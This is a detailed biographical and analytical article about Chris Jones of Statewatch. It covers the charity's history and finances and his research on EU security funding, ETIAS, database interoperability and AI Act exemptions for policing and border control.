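# Chris Jones, researcher and former executive director of Statewatch

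## Career at Statewatch, 2010 to 2026

Chris Jones is a researcher at Statewatch, a London charity that monitors policing, border control, surveillance and state secrecy in the European Union and the United Kingdom. He joined in 2010, was executive director from September 2020 to January 2026, and stepped back in February 2026 to work only on research. These dates come from his Statewatch staff profile, *Chris Jones*, which lists his subjects as policing, migration, privacy, data protection and security technologies. Many pages still list him as executive director, which is out of date.

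There is little public information about his life before 2010. His profile adds only that he speaks English and Spanish and works from England. It gives no birth date, degree or earlier job, although Statewatch's *Our staff and trustees* includes such details for some of his colleagues. Several other public figures share his name, so a source about "Chris Jones" may be about someone else unless it connects him to Statewatch.

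### Statewatch and its methods

The investigative journalist Tony Bunyan founded Statewatch in 1991 and directed it for almost three decades. Before founding it, he had spent some twenty years writing about the British police and security services. He had reported for the London magazine *Time Out*, helped found the bulletin *State Research*, and run the policing unit of the Greater London Council, according to Statewatch's obituary, *Tony Bunyan, 1941-2024* (2024).

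In a reflection that Statewatch published when he retired, Bunyan traced the idea for the organisation to autumn 1990. Claudia Roth, then leader of the Greens in the European Parliament, had invited him to Strasbourg to discuss the coming Maastricht Treaty, which would give the EU a formal role in policing and immigration. The first Statewatch bulletin came out in March 1991. Governments signed the treaty only in February 1992, so Statewatch's later statement that Bunyan saw the need for the organisation after the signing cannot be right.

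Statewatch is the working name of the Libertarian Research and Education Trust, which dates from 1981 and became a charitable company in 2013, according to Statewatch's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). Its accounts are listed under the trust's name.

Its main subject is what the EU calls justice and home affairs, the policy area that covers policing, borders, migration, asylum and criminal justice. Three EU agencies come up again and again in Jones's work:

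- Europol supports national police forces and analyses their data.
- Frontex is the border and coast guard agency, and among other things it coordinates deportation flights.
- eu-LISA runs the large databases that police, border and migration authorities search.

Much of the lawmaking in this area happens in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, and many of the working papers stay unpublished. Obtaining them has been Statewatch's core activity from the start. Between 1992 and 2004, Bunyan attended every meeting of the justice and home affairs ministers as a journalist because, he recalled, there was no other way to get documents while ministers were still discussing them.

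A 2001 EU law, Regulation 1049/2001, opened a more regular route to unpublished documents held by EU institutions and agencies, through a formal application called an access to documents request. If the institution handles the request badly, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Statewatch complained to the Ombudsman about Europol and Frontex, arguing that neither agency met its legal duties on public access. In January 2021 the Ombudsman set out a new transparency framework and both agencies committed to plans for following it, according to Statewatch's *Activity report 2021* (2022). The procedure had begun in 2019, under Bunyan, and ended a few months into Jones's time as director.

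Statewatch's other source is leaks. It counted more than 130 leaked official documents among its publications in 2021, including letters between Frontex and other authorities about pushbacks, the practice of forcing migrants back across a border without hearing their claims. Lawyers suing Frontex at the EU's Court of Justice cited one of those letters. Publishing leaks carries some risk. In 2024 a member of the European Parliament from the far-right Patriots for Europe group asked the European Commission whether it was considering action against the Statewatch website. No action had followed by the time of Statewatch's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

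Statewatch makes most of what it collects public. It has a searchable database of more than 35,000 items, an online archive of over 9,000 official EU documents from 1976 to 2000, and a paper library in London. Statewatch takes sides, and Jones (2025), in *Annual Report 2024*, called its reporting and analysis "a form of opposition" to the measures it covers. Readers who distrust that stance can often check Statewatch's interpretation against the underlying document.

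### Researcher, 2010 to 2020

Statewatch had roughly twice the income when Jones arrived as when he took charge. Its old trust, the Libertarian Research and Education Trust, took in £187,230 in 2010 and £258,460 in 2011, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the trust. By 2019 its income had fallen to £87,030, according to the Commission's entry for *The Libertarian Research and Education Trust*.

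Little is on record about his duties in those ten years beyond what he published, mainly reports on EU databases, borders and security spending. Bunyan singled out *Market Forces* (2017) as the successor to an earlier Statewatch investigation of the European security industry that readers had downloaded more than a million times.

Bunyan retired as director in the autumn of 2020 and became director emeritus, an advisory post he held until his death in September 2024. Jones took over management, while Bunyan planned to keep writing news and filing document requests. In the announcement, Jones called him "the driving force behind Statewatch's work for almost 30 years" and promised to uphold his vision. Bunyan wrote with pride of how much "so few staff for so little pay" had produced, and Jones now had to deal with both the small staff and the low pay.

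### Executive director, 2020 to 2026

Statewatch credits Jones, as director, with writing and carrying out its first strategic plan, formalising its working practices and widening its network. The annual reports, several of which he signed, contain more detail.

Staff, trustees and volunteer contributors worked on the plan together for most of 2021, and Statewatch ran its first audience survey in ten years, which received just over 170 responses. The plan covered 2022 to 2026 and set three objectives: to strengthen civil society's access to information, to expose and challenge new means of surveillance and coercion, and to build a more sustainable organisation. In Statewatch's *Activity report 2022* (2023), Jones wrote that the plan did not fundamentally change what Statewatch did or why, but was useful because it provided clearer objectives and a framework for the work.

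The new practices were basic for a charity that was already thirty years old. An outside consultant reviewed its governance in 2020, and over the following year the trustees acted on the recommendations while staff compiled the internal policies into a handbook. The director later began holding monthly one-to-one meetings with each employee. Statewatch hired its first communications worker at the end of 2023, and in 2024 it adopted its first communications strategy and its first manual of financial procedures. It still had no formal policy on reserves when the trustees approved the 2024 accounts in September 2025.

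In November 2021, Migreurop, a Euro-African group of migration researchers and activists, elected Statewatch as one of three co-presidents of its governing body. Statewatch also worked with European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, and joined the Protect Not Surveil coalition in seeking protections for migrants in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Statewatch's own group of volunteer contributors had 30 members in 13 countries in 2021. A plan to involve them more closely stalled in 2024 after a first questionnaire, though outside contributors still wrote 18 articles that year.

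Statewatch did all of this with very few staff. In 2021 it had four, who together worked 12.5 days a week, the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, and in 2022 the total was 14 days a week. Everyone was part-time, and pay rose every year from 2021 to 2024 from a low level.

The table shows Statewatch's finances and output. The financial figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the current charity, except for 2023 spending, which comes from Statewatch's accounts. The output figures are Statewatch's own.

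| Year | Income | Spending | News articles | Longer analyses | Official documents published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £139,780 | £72,110 | 345 | 18 | 130+ |
| 2022 | £44,280 | £112,450 | 159 | 8 | 100+ |
| 2023 | £312,290 | £118,875 | 139 | 17 | 135 |
| 2024 | £153,000 | £195,370 | 80 | 20 | about 120 |

For 2023, the Charity Commission lists spending of £193,410, but the accounts give £118,875. Someone appears to have entered the surplus as expenditure, since subtracting £118,875 from the year's income of £312,289 leaves £193,414, within £4 of the Commission's figure. The accounts also balance from one year to the next with the lower figure.

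Statewatch's income varied widely because it depended on a few grants. The Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of the foundation network set up by George Soros, paid a closing grant in 2021, and Statewatch relied on it through 2022. By the end of that year the charity had only £9,530 left. In 2023 a further Open Society grant of £157,596 made up half of its income. The 2024 accounts show no new money from that source, and Statewatch spent about £42,000 more than it received that year, though it still held £160,576 at the end of it.

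Statewatch's spending nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, while the number of news articles it published fell by more than three quarters. Statewatch has not directly explained the fall, but the most likely reason is its reliance on project grants, which made up 90% of its income in 2024 and pay for specific projects rather than daily news. One grant paid for the research behind *Automating Authority*, the 2025 report on AI in policing and border control. Another funded a regular bulletin on border policy, which accounts for nearly 70 of the official documents Statewatch published in 2024. Jones complained that the shortage of core funding, which is not tied to a project, made it hard for Statewatch to pursue its own objectives. For example, its strategic plan included further complaints to the Ombudsman, but it could not take them forward in 2024 because no grant covered them.

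Almost everything on record about Jones's directorship comes from Statewatch, including the figures published by the Charity Commission. An accountant examined the 2024 accounts and raised no concerns, but an independent examination is a lighter check than an audit, and he gave no opinion on whether the accounts present a true and fair view. In its annual reports, Statewatch also counts mentions by others, such as 27 in the press in 2024 and more than 450 in academic papers in 2021, but it doesn't explain how it counted them.

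Some of the claims refer to outside documents that anyone can look up. The UK government cited a Statewatch report in its guidance for officials deciding Turkish asylum claims, according to Statewatch's *Activity report 2023* (2024). An Austrian administrative court cited another Statewatch report, written by exiled Turkish lawyers, in December 2024. These citations are decent evidence that officials read and use Statewatch's publications.

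Evidence that Statewatch changed policy is weaker, and the organisation is fairly open about this. It helped European Digital Rights draft a paper on a law expanding Prüm, the network that links national police databases. Members of the European Parliament tabled almost all of the amendments based on the paper, and the civil liberties committee adopted many of them, but few remained after closed negotiations with national governments. In 2022, Frontex and Europol officials answered two parliamentary questions based on Statewatch research, but Jones found their answers "neither particularly detailed nor useful".

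### The change of director, 2025–26

Statewatch advertised for a new director on 6 September 2025 and closed applications a month later. The advertisement, *Executive Director* (2025), offered £40,180 for four days a week at an organisation of one to five people. Jones was still at the top of the staff list in January 2026, with three colleagues: a consultant researcher, a head of communications and a finance and administration worker.

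His successor, Alamara Khwaja Bettum, joined in December 2025, so the two overlapped for about two months. According to a later version of Statewatch's *Our staff and trustees*, Bettum is a qualified immigration lawyer who specialises in asylum, family reunion and human rights, and worked with migrants and refugees for more than ten years, first in Iraqi Kurdistan and then in Britain. Jones and Bunyan had both come to the post from research and journalism.

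In March 2026 Statewatch published a video interview in which Jones and Bettum discuss his fifteen years there, the state of civil liberties and where the organisation should go next. In the text beside the video, Statewatch credits him with the plan, the practices and the network but does not quote him. Statewatch's only written explanation for his stepping down is in his profile, which says he wanted to concentrate on research.

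Statewatch's programme was larger when he returned than when he took it over. A project to monitor EU justice and home affairs law, spending and practice runs from July 2025 to June 2028, and another, on border technologies, runs to February 2027. The journalist Melissa Pawson joined as editorial and research coordinator in August 2026, according to Statewatch's *Melissa Pawson*.

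## Research on EU databases, borders and security spending

Jones works mainly from EU laws and drafts, budget records, and the reports that agencies and auditors write about the systems they run or inspect. Between 2012 and 2019 he wrote many short analyses for Statewatch, most of them about a single measure or agency. European Sources Online, a catalogue based in Cardiff, lists 33 entries under the name Chris Jones, at least one of them twice. Their subjects include secrecy at the EU's Intelligence Analysis Centre, fingerprints in identity cards, cross-border undercover policing, Frontex's dealings with non-EU states and the difficult start of the Prüm police network.

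In January 2014, Jones and Ben Hayes published two studies on EU counter-terrorism. One catalogued the measures the EU had adopted since 11 September 2001, and the other covered how the EU assesses the impact, legitimacy and effectiveness of its counter-terrorism laws.

### *Market Forces* and the security budget

Jones wrote *Market Forces* (2017), a report on EU funding for security technology. Statewatch published it with the Transnational Institute, a research and campaigning organisation in Amsterdam. For the report, he examined hundreds of EU-funded research projects and traced which organisations received the money. *The visible hand* (Jones, 2016) analyses the EU's industrial policy for the security sector.

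Jones calculated that the EU had allocated at least €8 billion to security between 2014 and 2020. He listed four budgets:

- €3.8 billion for the Internal Security Fund, which supports national police and border authorities
- €3.1 billion for the Asylum, Migration and Integration Fund, parts of which also serve security policy
- €2.4 billion for home affairs agencies such as Europol and Frontex
- €1.7 billion for the European Security Research Programme, which pays for new technology

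These add up to €11 billion. Without the asylum fund they come to €7.9 billion, so the headline figure probably excludes that fund. Either way, the total is about 1% of the EU's €1 trillion budget for the period. Jones acknowledged that the share was small but emphasised the growth, since a decade earlier the EU had no dedicated budgets for security, justice or home affairs.

Jones examined the research programme most closely. It distributed €1.4 billion from 2007 to 2013, and the table shows the main recipients he named for that period.

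| Recipient | Type | Projects | EU funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer Institute, Germany | Research institute | 85 | €51.5 million |
| Swedish Defence Research Institute | Research institute | 53 | €31.8 million |
| TNO, Netherlands | Research institute | 54 | €30.0 million |
| Thales | Company | 63 | €28.5 million |
| Selex | Company | 54 | €23.2 million |
| French atomic and alternative energy commission | Research institute | 39 | €15.0 million |
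| BAE Systems | Company | 32 | €14.2 million |
| Indra | Company | 16 | €12.3 million |

Private companies received almost €552 million, about 40% of the programme. They got nearly 25% more per project than from EU research programmes in fields such as health and energy. But the three largest recipients in the table are research institutes. Jones replied that many such institutes shared the industry's aims and had held seats on the body that advised the Commission on the programme.

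His main argument is about who designed the programme. In 2003 the EU endorsed a "Group of Personalities" to plan research on homeland security technology, and the group's proposals became the programme that entered the EU budget in 2007. Statewatch had argued in earlier reports that the EU largely outsourced this design to the industry's major companies, which could then apply for the grants and sell the resulting products back to governments. Jones found that the industry's links to the programme had continued. By 2017 Alberto de Benedictis, a former senior employee of the arms company Finmeccanica who had also chaired the industry's lobby group, was chair of the Commission's advisory group. Its other members included current or former employees of Airbus, Morpho and the Spanish state arms company Isdefe, along with officials from Europol and the Dutch police.

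Membership lists and grant records are good evidence that industry had access and helped set the agenda. They are weaker evidence that companies changed any particular decision, because governments often wanted the same technology. In Jones's own account, for example, the Commission proposed a broader research theme in 2011, with more attention to solidarity and social questions, but national officials and members of the European Parliament, some with close connections to the industry, rejected it. Jones also noted that the Commission sometimes turned down industry proposals. His description of the relationship as a "state-corporate merger" therefore goes further than his evidence. In the report's press release (Statewatch, 2017), he more carefully attributed the agenda to the "intertwined interests" of corporations and EU institutions.

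Jones is more persuasive on the timing of funding and legislation, which anyone can check against budgets and laws. The Commission began funding Eurosur, a border surveillance system, in 2007, six years before the EU passed the law establishing it. In 2012 it put €50 million into national systems for analysing air passenger records, and the law followed in 2016. By the time members of the European Parliament voted, governments had already spent money on the systems.

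However, a research grant doesn't mean that anyone will use the result. The EU contributed €13 million to TALOS, a project to build a border patrol robot, but its reviewers conceded that the machine might be too complex for border agencies to use. Jones concluded that bureaucratic inefficiency and impractical projects were perhaps the greatest constraint on the EU's security plans. The Commission wanted to use EU funds to develop technology and then to buy it, but he found that this had not yet happened.

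### *Automated Suspicion* and the path of one traveller

*Automated Suspicion* (Jones, 2020) describes the systems the EU planned to use to screen foreign visitors. It draws on legislation, Council papers, usage statistics and audits. Jones is the sole author, and Yurema Pallarés Pla did additional research.

Much of the report concerns the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, which will screen visa-exempt travellers before they set out. It will apply to citizens of 59 countries travelling to 30 European ones, according to the Government of the Netherlands. Under the 2018 law that created it, an application from, say, a Canadian architect would go through these steps:

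1. The architect fills in an online form with her name, address, nationality, education, occupation and parents' first names. She also discloses any criminal convictions, stays in war zones and deportation orders from the past ten years, or twenty years for terrorism convictions.
2. ETIAS compares her details with EU and Interpol databases. A match might mean that police want her arrested, that she once applied for asylum in the EU, or that someone has reported her passport stolen.
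3. The system checks her against a new watchlist. Europol and national authorities will use it for people they suspect of terrorism or other serious crimes, and also for people they believe may commit such crimes in the future.
4. The system applies screening rules, which look for travellers who resemble a risk group. Analysts and data-mining software derive these rules from statistics on overstays and refusals of entry, and from reports on security threats and epidemics. The traits they can use include age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation, so the architect could match a rule without having any record at all.
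5. If nothing matches, she gets her authorisation automatically. If something does, staff at a central unit run by Frontex verify the match and send the file to a national unit for manual review. National authorities can veto an application that matches data they supplied. Europol can give its view but has no veto.
6. The national unit decides. It must refuse her if her passport appears as lost, stolen or invalid, or if an alert bars her from entry. In other cases it weighs the information, and if it has doubts it can approve the trip but add a flag telling border guards to question her.

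The traveller should have an answer within 96 hours, though a request for documents or an interview can extend this. An authorisation lasts three years unless her passport expires sooner. Before she boards, the airline enters her passport details in a portal, which returns "OK" or "NOT OK". The airline can face a fine for carrying her without a valid authorisation.

ETIAS stores no fingerprints. When a traveller with an ETIAS authorisation arrives, border guards take four fingerprints and a photograph for the Entry/Exit System, a separate database that records border crossings and identifies people who overstay.

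### Interoperability

Steps like these depend on interoperability, which means linking separate EU databases so that one search covers several of them. The EU used to keep each database separate, with its own legal purpose. Under laws passed in 2019, a Common Identity Repository will combine names, dates of birth, passport details, fingerprints and photographs from five systems: ETIAS, the Entry/Exit System, and the databases on visas, asylum seekers and non-EU nationals with criminal convictions. It will initially have room for 300 million records. The rest of an application, such as the architect's occupation, stays in ETIAS.

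A second component, the Multiple-Identity Detector, will compare every new file with the other systems. If it finds the same or similar identity data, it will create a "yellow link". An official must then work out whether the two files belong to one person with a legitimate explanation, one person committing fraud, or two people with similar details.

Police will also be able to search the repository when someone has no identity document, refuses to cooperate or gives details that an officer doubts, even if the officer isn't checking immigration status. National law will govern most of what happens after a search.

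Jones's main legal objection is that this breaks purpose limitation, the data protection rule that authorities should collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. He quoted the Commission's own 2010 description of a single EU information system with multiple purposes as a "gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy rights. The comparison is fair but inexact, because the underlying databases remain separate and only the identity data moves into the shared repository.

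### The case for ETIAS and Jones's objections

EU institutions have presented the new systems as necessary to keep EU citizens safe. eu-LISA, which is developing ETIAS, says the system's key function is to verify that visa-exempt visitors meet the entry requirements before they travel. These visitors currently undergo no equivalent check before leaving home. The United States, Canada and Australia already run similar schemes, and the Commission expects to process most applications within minutes, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

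Jones doubted that more data would make anyone safer, because authorities already struggled with the data they had. His best evidence comes from the EU itself. In 2018 its Fundamental Rights Agency found data quality problems in every large EU database it studied. In the visa database, officials had attached some fingerprints to the wrong person's file, which produced false matches. The European Court of Auditors had also reported serious problems. Linking the databases allows an error in one to affect decisions based on another.

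He was particularly worried about Interpol's database of lost and stolen passports, because governments have used it against their opponents. In July 2017, the Turkish journalist Sevgi Akarçesme had to leave a flight from Brussels to New York after the Turkish authorities falsely reported her passport as lost or stolen. Under ETIAS, a report like that would lead to an automatic refusal. The traveller could appeal, but only under the law of the country that refused her and probably in a foreign language. This objection is hard to answer, because the law leaves officials no discretion in such cases.

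Jones pointed out that no EU institution had publicly explained why the watchlist was necessary. Existing systems could already hold data on people the authorities regarded as potential criminals.

Jones objected that the screening rules could reproduce old prejudices. If officials have refused more people from some countries in the past, rules based on those refusals will mark new applicants from the same places as risks. The law forbids decisions based solely on automated profiling, but he argued that a warning from the system could still sway the official reviewing a file, as researchers had found with police use of facial recognition. Because that research concerned a different technology, it is weak evidence of how often ETIAS reviewers will overrule a match.

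The EU has since addressed part of this problem. A fundamental rights board that advises Frontex has given nationality and place of residence as examples of prohibited risk indicators, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, published in April 2026, describes the board's example of an applicant from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. Jones had reported that the legislation included both as indicators, so the screening rules would become considerably narrower if Frontex follows the guidance.

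Jones also predicted that the identity repository would encourage more police identity checks and therefore more ethnic profiling. There is good evidence that police in several EU countries already stop people because of their ethnicity. It is a reasonable guess that the repository will make them do so more often, but nobody could test this in 2020.

### ETIAS in late 2026

ETIAS is still not running, and the EU has set no launch date. It was officially due to start in the last quarter of 2026. In mid-June, eu-LISA's management board discussed a postponement, according to Travelweek, citing the *Financial Times*. In July the Commission told Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place", and the EU's travel website later dropped the 2026 date. Rowland (2026) reported in *ETIAS* that by October a launch before 2027 looked unlikely. The planned fee has risen from €7 to €20.

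The main cause of the ETIAS delay is the Entry/Exit System, which must work reliably before ETIAS can start. It became fully operational on 10 April 2026, but led to long queues at some airports. Corry's *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (2026) reports that countries could suspend some biometric checks at busy times until 6 September, and that nine then received more time. According to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*, border guards probably won't turn travellers away for lacking an authorisation in the first six months after ETIAS starts, and people making their first trip since the launch will probably have a further six-month grace period.

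According to a Council of the EU paper (2025), two parts of the wider design, the Multiple-Identity Detector and the upgraded visa database, were planned for after 2026. eu-LISA's management board has since adopted a roadmap for 2027 and 2028.

Data protection is another unsolved problem. In a report published on 31 March 2026, Frontex warned of a growing risk that it would not have the required data protection impact assessment ready. It blamed "the persistence of legal uncertainty" on the Commission, which had not issued legal guidance due in 2024. The warning is credible because Frontex will run the central unit and has a strong interest in the system working. Statewatch reported the warning in the April article. That article has no byline, and Statewatch's other articles from that spring are also unsigned in its archive, so it is unclear which of them, if any, Jones wrote after returning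 to research in February.

ETIAS also faces a challenge at the EU Court of Justice. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul a 2024 law creating the country's national ETIAS unit. The Belgian Constitutional Court (2025) referred a question to the EU court, which received it on 17 December 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026) shows that the question concerns the EU regulation itself, although Statewatch described it as a test of the Belgian law. The regulation defines a security risk as a threat to "public policy, internal security or international relations" in any member state. The Belgian judges asked whether this definition is too vague to satisfy purpose limitation. If the EU court finds that it is, the ruling will affect ETIAS everywhere, and EU lawmakers may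 have to rewrite the definition.

Jones had raised purpose limitation as an objection to the identity repository in 2020, and this case applies the same principle to ETIAS. eucrim's *Case C-846/25* lists the referral but no judgment so far. It also lists AI screening as a subject of the case, although the question in the Official Journal doesn't mention it. eu-LISA has announced that ETIAS may use AI, and the AI Act gives EU databases running before August 2027 until at least the end of 2030 to comply. In 2022, however, the court ruled out using AI to set the criteria for screening air passengers, because people might be unable to find out why the system had selected them. That ruling could restrict ETIAS's use of AI even where the AI Act allows it.

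ETIAS has yet to process an application, so nobody knows how many travellers it will wrongly match or how often reviewers will catch the mistake. Jones could learn from laws and planning papers what data the system would hold, who could search it and what officials must do after a match, but these documents contain no error rates. Similar information is missing even for systems that have run for years. Supporters of police access to Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database, had called it urgent, yet police and Europol searched the database only 449 times in 2019. Jones found that authorities had not collected the data needed to tell whether those searches helped solve any crimes.

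## The 2025 report on AI in policing and border control

In *Automating Authority* (2025), Jones and Romain Lanneau, a researcher at Statewatch, turned from the EU's databases to the artificial intelligence that its agencies are adding to them. The European AI & Society Foundation supported the work. Jones and Lanneau finished the manuscript in February, and Statewatch published it in April, while Jones was still director.

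The report relies mainly on access-to-documents requests, open data and material received unofficially. It warns readers not to expect "smoking guns", and most of its evidence consists of minutes, agendas, planning papers and consultants' studies.

The report uses "security AI" to mean AI that agencies use, or plan to use, for policing, border control, immigration, asylum and criminal justice. The term covers both facial recognition and a chatbot that answers questions about visa forms, so the number of projects in the report is a poor measure of how much harm they might do. The report calls the political and economic interests converging on this technology the "security AI complex", and acknowledges that the name is imperfect. It says that some people will see these developments as largely positive and others as largely negative, and that its authors are in the second group.

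### Exceptions in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses outright and permits high-risk ones subject to duties such as risk management and record-keeping. Many police and migration uses are on its high-risk list. The full text, Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, goes through the law in detail and argues that exceptions for security agencies undo much of this protection, starting with the bans:

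- Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not extend to immigration, asylum or border control.
- The Act forbids using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. An unclearly worded exception allows the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and possibly any biometric categorisation by police.
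- Police may not identify people live in public places with facial recognition or similar tools. They may do so to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in certain listed offences.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions. Police and border guards may, although such systems count as high-risk.

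The rules on live identification are stricter than Jones and Lanneau's phrase "supposed bans" suggests. A country must first pass a law allowing it, and police normally need advance authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the authority refuses.

The gaps for border control are harder to defend. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, noted that lawmakers had banned emotion recognition at work and in schools because of the imbalance of power in those settings. It argued that this reasoning applies even more strongly to policing, and also to borders and asylum.

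The Act does not apply to AI used for national security, even when the police use it. It also does not apply when European police use AI run by foreign authorities or international organisations under cooperation agreements, provided there are "adequate safeguards", which the Act does not define. Jones and Lanneau give the example of INSIGHT, an analysis platform that Interpol is developing with European money.

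Providers, the companies or agencies that develop AI systems, can also decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance on the grounds that it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Most of the safeguards then no longer apply. However, any system that profiles people stays high-risk, so providers cannot exempt some of the technology that worries Jones and Lanneau most, such as systems that screen travellers.

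A provider that exempts its own system must still document its reasons and enter the system in an EU register. The Commission later tried to abolish this registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version, according to the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The public can consult most of the register, but high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor and national supervisors can see. Providers do not have to describe the data these systems use or their operating logic. Jones and Lanneau call this a "silicon curtain". They accept there are arguments for keeping particular investigations secret, but say the public should know what methods the police have. This is one of their best objections, because the secrecy covers whole categories of technology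 whether or not publicity would harm an investigation. It also leaves oversight to data protection authorities, 80% of which lacked enough money for their existing duties in a 2021 survey.

In an emergency, police can deploy a high-risk system without prior authorisation. They must request authorisation during or after use, and if the supervisor refuses, they have to stop and discard the results. Jones and Lanneau think this exception assumes that some AI system could protect society from an exceptional threat. They thought it "highly doubtful that any such AI system exists or will be built". They wrote this in February 2025 without offering technical evidence, and AI has advanced considerably since, so it is best read as an opinion from that time. Their legal objection does not depend on this opinion. If such systems appear, police will have more reason to use the exception.

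### A visa applicant outside the EU

The EU plans to check visa applications against risk indicators much like those for ETIAS. The system could, for example, flag a nurse in Manila who applies for a short-stay visa, and the consulate could then refuse her application.

If she were in the EU, the Act would entitle her to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role in the decision, unless EU or national law restricted that right. The authority would have to tell her that it had used a high-risk system, and would normally need her consent before testing an experimental one on her. Jones and Lanneau interpret the Act as giving her none of these rights in Manila, because it does not protect affected people outside the EU.

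Other laws may fill part of the gap. EU data protection law may give her a right to an explanation. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights may do so too, because it guarantees an effective remedy and she can hardly challenge a refusal without knowing the grounds for it. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2022 ruling on air passenger screening. The Charter also requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but that article is addressed to EU bodies, and national consulates decide on visas. How much of this protection she can rely on will remain unclear until a court rules on such a case.

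Statewatch's press release, *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, went further and said the Act would provide "no protection" to people applying for visas and travel authorisations. That is too strong. The provision it cites applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows. This supports the claim that the nurse loses her individual rights. But the Act also covers the agencies that build and use the system, and their duties to manage risks and keep records do not depend on where she lives. She would benefit indirectly from those duties, even though she could not demand an explanation under the Act.

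### How long existing systems are exempt

Statewatch also told journalists that the Act contained "a total exemption" until at least 2031 for high-risk AI used by EU and national authorities. The report's list of loopholes includes almost the same claim, but with 2030 as the date. Both claims are wrong because, as the report's own detailed section explains, the delay applies only to systems already in use before certain dates.

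The relevant provision is Article 111. Its first paragraph covers AI in the EU's large databases (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). Its second covers other high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote it in July 2026. The table shows the rules for the kinds of system that police and migration authorities use.

| Type of system | Qualifies if introduced before | Must comply by |
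|---|---|---|
| AI in large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk AI for public authorities | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk AI for private use | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | No fixed date |

The Act's bans apply even to systems that qualify for the exemption. Systems outside the EU databases also lose the exemption early if their design changes significantly. The 2031 date is roughly right only for the databases, since other public authorities have until August 2030.

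The 2026 amendments brought the law closer to Statewatch's broad claim. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for systems on the Act's list, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. A police force that introduces a new high-risk system in September 2026 now has until August 2030 to comply, whereas the original law would have required it to comply from the start.

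According to the preamble to the amendments, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a product reached the market. A police force could therefore buy a facial recognition product in 2029 and still qualify, as long as someone had sold the same model before December 2027 and its design had not changed.

The dates for EU databases stayed the same. If ETIAS is delayed past August 2027, its AI screening may have to meet the Act's requirements from the first day.

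The European Union also widened the grounds on which providers and users of AI may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Jones and Lanneau had been sceptical of such efforts, arguing that "debiasing" an algorithm does nothing about discrimination by the police and border agencies that use it. That is a fair point about policy, but a system that wrongly flags fewer people would still help those it no longer flags.

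### What the documents show

One document in the report concerns the European Clearing Board, an informal body of national police representatives that senior police officials set up in 2020 to help steer Europol's Innovation Lab. The board's group on AI, which France and the Netherlands were leading in 2023, lobbied governments while they negotiated the AI Act in the Council of the EU. In a planning paper from February 2023, officials at the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which Europol hosts, wrote that the group had "triggered important changes in the Council position" on the definition of AI, remote biometrics and exceptions to publishing which AI systems the police use.

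Agendas obtained by Statewatch show that the group met at least 19 times between the proposal of the Act and its adoption, and discussion of the Act was scheduled for all but one of those meetings. The agendas are good evidence of sustained lobbying, but they don't establish what it achieved. The claim that it succeeded comes from officials who worked closely with the group and had reason to advertise its results. Jones and Lanneau acknowledge in the detailed section that they could not verify this claim, but in their summary they state as fact that police lobbying was part of the reason for the loopholes.

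The claim also concerns the Council's position about ten months before governments and Parliament agreed on the final law. The closed register matches what the police group wanted. In March 2023, however, the group listed the amendments with the most impact on police. One of them proposed classifying emotion recognition as high-risk, and that classification became law.

eu-LISA's plan for a "centre of excellence" for AI came to nothing. The consultancy Deloitte appears to have been the first to suggest it, in a report for the Commission, and eu-LISA included it in a draft roadmap in October 2021. Deloitte then designed the centre after three workshops with eu-LISA and the Commission's home affairs department. It would have coordinated AI strategy across justice and home affairs, with a visa chatbot as its first project.

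Jones and Lanneau objected that such a far-reaching plan had gone ahead without democratic scrutiny. They also presented it as an example of private companies' influence, but Deloitte had based its first report on interviews with EU officials, so the idea may have come from those officials. By February 2025 the plan seemed to have been dropped. eu-LISA's press office told Statewatch that the agency would act on it if governments and the Commission considered a centre necessary.

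In another consultants' study, from November 2022, a consortium including the technology company Unisys examined seven possible uses of AI for Frontex and eu-LISA in screening travellers. One would learn what normal behaviour looks like and mark anyone who deviated from it as "suspicious". The consultants wrote that the technology should not predict the future, but their design included a component called "Produce Predictions". They also said that the study was exploratory and that the agencies might not use AI in this way.

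The Commission has had trouble creating a shared pool of police data for training AI. In 2022 it offered to pay up to half the cost of an €8 million project and received no proposals. A smaller call led to TESSERA, a €1 million project that began in March 2024 with seven organisations, including the Spanish interior ministry and the Greek police. They were to map the kinds of data that police forces could share, such as photos, voice samples and text from websites, and study ways of anonymising it. The project was preparatory, and police forces were still a long way from training AI on a common European dataset.

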